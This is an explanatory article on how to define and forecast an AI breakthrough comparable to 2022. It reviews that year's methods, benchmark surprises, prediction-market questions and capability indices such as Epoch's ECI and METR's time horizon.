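# Forecasting an AI breakthrough on the scale of 2022 within a single year

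## What changed in AI in 2022

In 2022 artificial intelligence reached the general public. Image generators began turning typed sentences into usable pictures, and on 30 November the American company OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT that anyone could try on the web. The year has since become the standard comparison for a large, fast change in AI, so forecasting another like it requires knowing what happened in 2022. People usually treat four changes as one, though they came at different points in the year: researchers found new methods, systems scored higher on tests, the public got access, and people revised what they expected of AI. The release of ChatGPT, the event most people remember, was mainly a change in access.

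### Language models, benchmarks and scaling

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. The predictions depend on the numbers inside the model, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Developers set the parameters in pretraining by running the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusting them so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. The loss is a measure of the model's remaining prediction error.

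A model that predicts web pages well may not do what a user asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Learning from human feedback is a further round of training meant to fix this. People compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind they preferred.

Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Three matter for 2022. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests and is not multiple-choice. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing yields 25% and human experts score about 90%.

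Scaling means improving a system by giving a known method more data, parameters or compute, the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from those quantities. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential one in 2020, in which loss fell along a regular curve as models grew over many orders of magnitude. Companies responded by building bigger models. But a smooth loss curve doesn't show when a model will start getting algebra problems right, and a good part of the surprise in 2022 came from being unable to predict when such abilities would appear.

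### New methods and higher scores, January to June

In January, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the year's first notable method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It changed only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, and required no training. They placed a few worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before the question, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got the best score yet on GSM8K, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a separate program to check its answers. The method worked only in sufficiently large models, so it depended on earlier scaling.

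OpenAI described InstructGPT in March. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and proceeded in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, on 33,000 prompts.
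3. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, on 31,000 prompts.

The contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where answers were supposed to use only a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The tuning somewhat reduced accuracy on several standard benchmarks, and the team had to mix pretraining updates back in to recover most of the loss. InstructGPT was easier to use than GPT-3 but not clearly more capable. The technique was not new in principle, since other researchers had used it from 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later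 for summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the full range of prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's service.

In the same month DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, corrected the scaling law itself. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

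L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so on a fixed compute budget a bigger model must be trained on less text, and the best model has the N and D that minimize L. Kaplan's version implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, or a little over three times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every model and of losses measured partway through training, which made training on less data look worse than it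 is.

According to the new formula, the large models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the resulting rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher had one or two. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and was much cheaper to run. The team acknowledged that it had only two comparable models at that scale, but the gain came from a better balance of model size and training text, with no additional compute.

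Google's PaLM followed in April. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on AI forecasting, describes it as no more advanced in technique than GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. Its results appeared to confirm that the scaling laws held at the new size.

On 30 June, Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a score of 50.3% on MATH, up from a previous best of about 7%. The largest model produced 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the most common final answer as its reply. This voting helps because correct solutions agree on one answer, while wrong ones are spread over many. Larger models also did better. In single attempts, the version with 8 billion parameters solved 14.1% of the problems and the one with 62 billion solved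 27.6%. Nearly all the elements of this approach already existed, and the jump on MATH came from combining a large model, specialised text, written-out reasoning and voting.

### Image generators

In April, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, the successor to an image generator it had shown in January 2021. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. Both are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Stable Diffusion changed access to image generators more than it changed the method. OpenAI at first opened DALL-E 2 only to selected users, while people could download Stable Diffusion for free, run it at home on a good graphics card, and modify it.

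Observers disagreed about how important this was. The newsletter *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called DALL-E 2 very impressive but doubted that DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla were bigger steps than the original DALL-E or GPT-3. It counted four or five equally exciting results in the preceding decade. In December, Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in 2023 in AI* (2022) presented predictions by members of the Stanford University institute. One of them, the computer scientist Percy Liang, named text and image generation as the year's big story and expected video to be next.

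### ChatGPT

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, made with the same methods except for slight differences in data collection. For the new data, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and object to false premises. Its underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public release. AIwire (2022) reported that week that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, so few people outside the company could have known about it.

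Before ChatGPT launched, programmers could already buy access to OpenAI models with most of its ability. Two days before the launch, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was, like ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model tuned with human feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) described it as better than its predecessors at complex instructions and longer texts. Its predecessor, davinci-002, had been available outside OpenAI for months, and the Minerva team had used it as a comparison in June. The ChatGPT launch post reported no benchmark scores but listed weaknesses, including plausible-sounding wrong answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording.

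The launch changed who could use such a model and how easily. ChatGPT was free, ran in a browser and did not need carefully built prompts. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) reports that it reached one million users within five days and 100 million within two months, while GPT-3 took up to two years to reach its first million. The five-day figure comes from a tweet by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and neither ChatGPT figure is an audited count. Even if both are well off, ChatGPT was adopted far faster than GPT-3, and no comparable difference in the underlying model explains this.

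### How far the year surprised forecasters

Expectations are harder to measure than benchmark scores, but for 2022 there is an unusually clean record. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Forecasters had to predict the best published score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first round with the results:

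| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Steinhardt had initially thought the forecasts aggressive because they had MATH passing 50% by 2025, but Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains part of the miss, perhaps enough to make some of the MMLU forecasts defensible. It doesn't explain all of it, because Samotsvety, a separate group of paid forecasters who had no such limit,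 still put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

However, the size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck, because Minerva appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. The MMLU miss is stronger evidence, because by March 2022 Chinchilla had passed both the 2022 forecast and the 63.4% forecast for June 2023. The surprise was only partly repeated the next year. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his own new forecast. Users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

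AI researchers did no better in a survey Katja Grace ran in the summer of 2022. They predicted when AI would reach a list of milestones, such as giving good answers to questions with no definite correct answer. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and according to Alexander, the judges credited it with five milestones that the median respondent had placed four to ten years away. Some of the error was due to inattention. Respondents did not expect an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program had already beaten top players in 2019.

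Metaculus also gives a running record of expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do. Its easier question asks when a single system will, among other things, pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that judges take for human), do well on an American college entrance exam and play a video game. The median forecast fell by nearly twenty years in fourteen months:

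| Date of reading | Median date for the easier AGI question |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The first two readings come from Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and the discussion beneath it, the third from *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, and the October reading from Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The rest come from a blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), whose author checked Metaculus occasionally and whose dates fit the same question. Nearly all of the fall in the median came before ChatGPT's launch. Nine days after the launch, the median was at most about a year earlier than at the end of October, and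 the blogger concluded that ChatGPT had moved it little, if at all. Forecasters who explained their predictions in April mostly cited PaLM. One of them, whom Alexander quotes, granted that the results had been predictable but said they still removed uncertainty about whether scaling would keep working. In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single model that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and controlled a robot arm, which is close to what the question requires.

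These dates are a poor measure of how much AI had changed. The median had already been 2032 in 2020, after GPT-3, and had then moved about fifteen years later for no obvious reason, so part of the drop in April only reversed that move. A commenter on Leong's post also counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month before, and newcomers with earlier dates would pull the median down even if nobody changed their mind. Others suspected that alarm was spreading within a small community whose members read the same websites.

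Still, experienced forecasters were surprised too. In July 2020 Metaculus asked its users, in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), to predict what date its best forecasters would give for AGI two years later. The users' forecast was May 2035, with a one-in-four chance of a date before May 2031. The date the best forecasters actually gave was June 2030. Forecasters outside Metaculus still expected AGI much later. A Forecasting Research Institute tournament that closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, included a question stricter than Metaculus's easier AGI question and looser than its harder one. The Metaculus forecast for the harder question was then 2040. Hadshar reports that the tournament's experts gave a median of 2046, and its superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, gave 2060.

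## What would count as another change of that size

Nobody can assign a probability to "another 2022" until someone specifies which event would count. Surveys about AGI show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that different framings of the same definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Language models largely drafted the review. It also separates three stages that forecasters tend to conflate: a capability exists, people deploy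 it, and society changes.

Each of the four changes of 2022 (new methods, higher scores, public access and revised expectations) suggests a criterion for a comparable year, and a year can meet one without meeting the others.

### Four criteria and a rule for each

A usable rule needs a measure, a threshold and a twelve-month forecast window. The changes of 2022 should qualify under it, because otherwise it measures something of a different size. The thresholds below are judgements, but anyone could check whether they have been met.

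| Criterion | Resolution rule |
|---|---|
| New method | During the window a laboratory releases a model that uses a method new to public models. Within twelve months of that release, at least four of six laboratories, listed in advance, offer such models. |
| Capability | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises during the window by at least twice what the trend of the previous two years implied. |
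| Use or revenue | A new AI product gains 100 million users within twelve months of a launch in the window, or the largest AI developer's annualised revenue grows at least fivefold during the window. |
| Expert forecasts | In a repeated survey with the same wording and the same kind of respondents, the median date for AGI moves earlier by at least a third of the time that had remained. |

The first rule counts adoption because a laboratory that rebuilds its main product around a method is risking money on it, which is stronger evidence than a paper's claims. A bigger model or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is not a new method. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* uses a similar test, combining adoption by major laboratories with benchmark results and use in deployed products. 2022 passes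 the first rule only because rivals have a year to adopt the method, as OpenAI's rivals released chat assistants tuned with human feedback during 2023.

A broad index is a safer measure of capability than a single benchmark, where scores can jump because one team trained for it, as happened with Minerva on MATH. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* already uses the ECI, but with fixed score thresholds. The leading model scored 154 on 18 December 2025, and at the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the top score would reach 169 a year later. Doubling that pace would require a score of about 184.

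A precise rule can also fail because of the tests it uses. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* compares the best average score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 and of 2026. If the 2025 average is above 90.9%, a 10% improvement is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, 92.0% and 96.3% on three of the five. An improvement of less than 10% would therefore mostly reflect the age of the tests.

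The 100 million user figure comes from ChatGPT, and the count should exclude people who only find a new AI feature in an app they already use. The fivefold bar for revenue is above the industry's normal, very fast growth. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), puts the company's annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, so tripling would not count as a jump.

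The rule for forecasts uses a fraction of the time remaining because a fixed number of years becomes too large as the predicted date gets closer. The median moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those 13 years were 34% of the 38 then remaining, just over the required third. The median for Metaculus's easier AGI question moved by 19 of the remaining 26 years between October 2021 and October 2022. A Metaculus estimate for AGI stood at May 2033 on 24 December 2025, so it couldn't move 13 years earlier without landing in the past. Moving it by a third of the time remaining would take it to late 2030. Manifold's threshold is any estimate before 2030 "at some point in 2026". A single day's dip would meet that, so an average over a month would be better.

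The probability of a breakthrough depends as much on how the criteria are combined as on where each threshold is set. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four criteria has a 20% chance of being met in a given year. If they were independent, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the chance of meeting all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they always occurred together, both chances would be 20%. The real criteria are probably correlated, since a better method tends to raise scores and change minds. Even so, two forecasters with identical beliefs could report very different probabilities if one counted meeting any criterion as a breakthrough and the other required all four.

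### The Manifold question on the next paradigm

The closest existing forecast is *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on questions that anyone can write. Its point of comparison is the step from ordinary language models to OpenAI's o-series, the first reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It is described as "a fuzzy question" and requires a significant advance that is "different in some way". Smarter models and larger context windows do not count, and systems that handle video or sound "mostly" don't. The two examples that would count are a near-infinite context window and "an autonomous agent API", a service through which programmers could use an AI agent that acts on its own.

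A copy of the page stored on 12 July 2025 gives these odds:

| Half-year of release | Probability |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 10% |
| July–December 2025 | 23% |
| January–June 2026 | 24% |
| July–December 2026 | 18% |
| January–June 2027 | 14% |
| July–December 2027 | 7% |
| 2028 or later | 5% |

The odds imply a 42% chance for 2026. They deserve little weight because only three people had traded, and those traders had left 10% on a half-year that was already over. On 3 August 2025, Manifold still showed the same odds and the market was unresolved.

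The question's wording is a bigger problem than the thin trading. A near-infinite context window counts and a larger one doesn't, but there is no threshold between them. The agent example is worse, because someone could argue that it had already come true. Willison, a programmer who reviews each year in AI on his blog, calls Claude Code the most impactful event of 2025. Anthropic released the program, which uses a model to write, run and correct code, in February. Traders could have disagreed over whether it met the description and required a "yes" for the first half of 2025, or was a good product built on reasoning models. In the comments below the question, one trader wondered whether training across text, images and sound might count after all, and another expected the next big thing to be fewer invented facts.

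Questions about continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends, are narrower. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a conceptual advance that applies to general language models, that experts widely accept, and that is present in a model the public can use. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* is more specific about the mechanism. A model in the top ten of LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, must automatically and cumulatively store what it learns in its own parameters. Notes that it saves as text and rereads later do not count.

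Other questions concern the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a meaningfully different design that is much better in some respect and about as good at most tasks. Its creator added that continual learning is largely a separate matter, so a model that learns from experience would not necessarily count. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* copies a bet between researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is nearly the same question.

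| Event | Chance | Date of copy | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language-model paradigm by the end of 2025 | 32% | 12 July 2025 | Manifold |
| Major breakthrough in continual learning before 2026 | 25% | 12 July 2025 | Manifold |
| Major breakthrough in continual learning before 2027 | 40% | 29 October 2025 | Manifold |
| Significant new architecture by the end of 2026 | 28% | 9 May 2026 | Manifold |
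| Transformer-like models no longer lead on 1 January 2027 | 36% | 19 April 2026 | Manifold |
| Transformers no longer lead on 1 January 2027 | 2% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Top-ten model that learns by changing its parameters, before 2028 | 57% | 9 May 2026 | Manifold |

The forecasts in this table for a new method by the end of 2026 range from 2% to 40%. The strangest gap is between the two transformer questions. The copies are five months apart and the crowds differ, but some of the 36% on Manifold may also reflect traders' doubt about how their question would treat designs that mix transformers with something else.

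### Which year a breakthrough belongs to

Even a well-defined event may not have an obvious date. Researchers invent a method, a laboratory trains a model with it, the company releases the model, and the public adopts it. These steps can be years apart. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts five years from the invention of the transformer to ChatGPT, and says most of that time went into scaling up. It argues that the next delay would be much shorter, because laboratories could quickly apply the computing power they already have to a new method.

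GPT-4's gains could count toward 2022 or 2023, depending on whether a model is dated by its training or its release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. The base model, before any tuning with human feedback, scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 70.0% and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. So three months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI already had a far more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT. Counting by training date would make 2022 an even bigger year than it looked at the time.

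Release is a better date for a forecast than the end of training, because outsiders can verify it and laboratories often don't disclose when training ended. But a release can look minor on the day. Anthropic announced Claude Code as the second item in a post about another model, as Willison notes, and its importance became clear only later. The rules for methods and users therefore date an event by its release but allow a further year to confirm it, so some forecasts can't be settled until a year after their window closes.

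Whether a year counts as a breakthrough can depend on where the counting stops. ChatGPT came out so late in 2022 that it reportedly reached 100 million users only in January 2023, so a rule that stopped counting on 31 December would find that 2022, the standard for the comparison, had failed on use. A rolling window of twelve months from the date of the forecast avoids this dependence on the end of the calendar year, but the forecaster must then state the start date. The Manifold odds of July 2025 implied a 47% chance for the twelve months to June 2026, 42% for calendar 2026, and 32% for the twelve months from July 2026. The window must also be chosen in advance, because the largest gain over many overlapping windows will usually exceed the gain in one chosen beforehand.

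### Grading 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full version in December. Many people in the field regard this as the biggest change in method since 2022, so 2024 is a good test of the rules.

The year 2024 meets the test for a change in method, but only because other laboratories are allowed a year to follow the first. By the end of December, OpenAI and Google had released reasoning models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a preview of one. DeepSeek's full version and the first reasoning models from xAI and Anthropic followed in January and February 2025. The year would have failed by a few weeks if the test had required four laboratories by 31 December.

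Whether 2024 qualifies on capability depends on the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 on. Growth in the first three months was at the old pace, so growth over the calendar year was about 1.7 times the trend. That is below a threshold of twice the trend but would meet one of 1.5 times.

The year clearly falls short on use. OpenAI released o1 to paying subscribers within ChatGPT, so the new method did not bring in a new public as ChatGPT had. The company's annualised revenue tripled from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $6 billion a year later, and it grew slightly faster the following year.

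The fourth criterion can't be applied to 2024. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treat the October 2023 survey as the latest large one, so there is no later survey to measure a change that year. Grace's team published the October 2023 results in January 2024, eight months before o1 existed, and someone who dated the shift by publication might credit it to 2024.

| Criterion | Verdict for 2024 | What would change it |
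|---|---|---|
| New method | Yes | Counting only laboratories that had followed by 31 December |
| Capability | No | A threshold of 1.5 times the trend |
| Use or revenue | No | A threshold below threefold growth in revenue |
| Expert forecasts | No verdict | A repeat of the large survey at the end of the year |

A forecaster who said in December 2023 that 2024 would bring a breakthrough on the scale of 2022 was therefore right about method but wrong about use. Whether the forecast was right about capability depends on a numerical threshold that the forecaster would have had to choose in advance.

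### Precise rules against vague ones

Critics say such rules miss what people mean by a breakthrough. In prediction market slang, someone who loses an otherwise sound bet on a technicality is a "rulescuck", as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explained in early 2026. Traders on the site Polymarket bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then disputed whether his jacket counted as one. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but the market on an invasion resolved "no" because its rules required an attempt to control territory. *Mantic Monday* argues that most of these disputes came from honest ambiguities, and that nobody can write rules for every possible situation beforehand.

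AI questions go wrong in the same way. The question on models that learn by changing their parameters had to be given more conditions in January 2026, after its author noticed that Google already let customers train small add-ons to its Gemini models. On the architecture question, an automated trader bought "yes" on the grounds that Mamba-3, a design without transformers, already met every condition. It put the chance at 75% when the market was at about 28%. Another trader told it to check the criteria again. A company's announcement is easier to verify, but it depends on how the company chooses to describe its models as much as on the models themselves. For example, The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year.

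Worse, a forecast made under vague rules can never turn out wrong. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, expects continual learning in 2027. The two forecasts differ by a year, but without a standard for "satisfying", both men could claim success whatever happens. One of Manifold's clauses for 2026 requires a model to remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human", and a trader complained of having no idea what result would meet it.

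Some rules fall between the two, using human judgement but limiting it. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* relies on published test results where they are clear and on the author's judgement where they are not. If the case is too close to call, the question resolves in the transformer's favour. For events that are harder to define, a rule can use the judgement of a panel. In the survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predict what share of their own panel will later choose a given description of AI in 2030. On average they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability and corrected the wording after a critic objected. The difference is large, because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance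 to a majority choosing it.

The claim "most experts think this matched 2022" can be tested if the panellists and a majority threshold are chosen in advance. A panel can also recognise a breakthrough that nobody thought to write a rule for. This is the critics' strongest argument, since any rule based on benchmarks would have missed ChatGPT. But panellists are exposed to the same excitement as everyone else, and they may judge 2022 by different standards. The main forecast should therefore use the four measured rules, each with its own probability, and the panel's vote should be a fifth question that doesn't overrule them.

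## How a break in the trend is measured

The capability rule is met if the best ECI score rose at least twice as fast as before. Checking this means comparing models that never took the same tests, because older benchmarks become too easy to show differences between newer models. Very hard tests cannot show differences between weaker models. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, although the second was much better than the first.

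### From many benchmarks to one scale

The ECI uses a method for joining benchmarks together that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and that the gap between the two determines the expected score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, from 0 to 1.
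- C_m is the capability of model m, one number for all benchmarks.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and gentle if they range from easy to very hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1.

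On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88%, and one at 160 would score 98%. The first two ten-point gains in capability each add 38 percentage points to the score, but the third adds only ten. A benchmark can therefore seem to show progress slowing down when the models are still improving at the same rate.

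The researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The method works because the benchmarks have models in common. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models scored only on the old one can be compared with models scored only on the new one. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

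The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore choose a zero and a unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

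Differences between scores are supposed to be comparable, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capable than 130, and a score of zero wouldn't mean a complete lack of ability. The ratio between two rates of progress doesn't depend on the unit, so the capability rule requires twice the earlier pace rather than a fixed number of points. The scores also move a little whenever Epoch AI adds data and recalculates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in the data from late 2025 and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition.

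Giving each model a single ECI score is a simplification, and a model that is excellent at one thing can get a low score. The predicted scores account for about 81% of the variation in the real ones for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and about 71% for those with more than 25. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

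### METR's time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of the same kind as the ECI's:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is a slope, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The logarithms of h and t take the place of capability and difficulty, respectively. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while the ECI has to infer it from the scores of AI models.

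In the METR figures that Epoch AI used in late 2025, the horizon is about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), five minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The estimates are less certain for the longest horizons, because few tasks are long enough to challenge those models. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 is from under two hours to more than twenty.

METR describes the trend by how long the time horizon takes to double. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's researchers saw signs in 2024 that this doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one, which is 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's data found a smaller and later change of 40%, starting in October 2024.

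The two measures rank models in mostly the same order. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and it accounted for 85% of the variation. The line implies a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, whose measured horizon was 2.3 hours. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### A jump in level and a change in speed

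A trend can break in two ways. A new method may lift scores once, after which progress continues at the old pace, or it may make progress permanently faster. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 8 points a year:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| One-off jump of 8 points in the first year | 100 | 116 | 124 | 132 |
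| Speed doubles from the first year | 100 | 116 | 132 | 148 |

After one year the jump and the speed-up look the same, and both satisfy the capability rule. By the third year they are 16 points apart, equal to two years of progress at the old pace. A one-year forecast can therefore come true before anyone knows whether the break was a jump or a speed-up.

A lasting speed-up also satisfies the rule only once, in its first year. In the second year of the faster trend, the index gains another 16 points, but the average of the previous two years is now 12, so the threshold rises to 24.

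### The 2024 acceleration

To look for a break, Epoch AI took the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, a period in which only 17 models set a record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to these scores, tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

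Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using measures that penalise the extra parameters. By the stricter measure the evidence favoured a break by about 5.7 to 1, which is decent but not overwhelming. Epoch also repeated the analysis on thousands of random resamplings of the data, to see how much the answer depended on a few models. The 90% ranges were wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
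|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Some speed-up is likely, but the data can't show whether it reached the factor of two that the capability rule requires. The verdict that 2024 narrowly missed the threshold is therefore uncertain.

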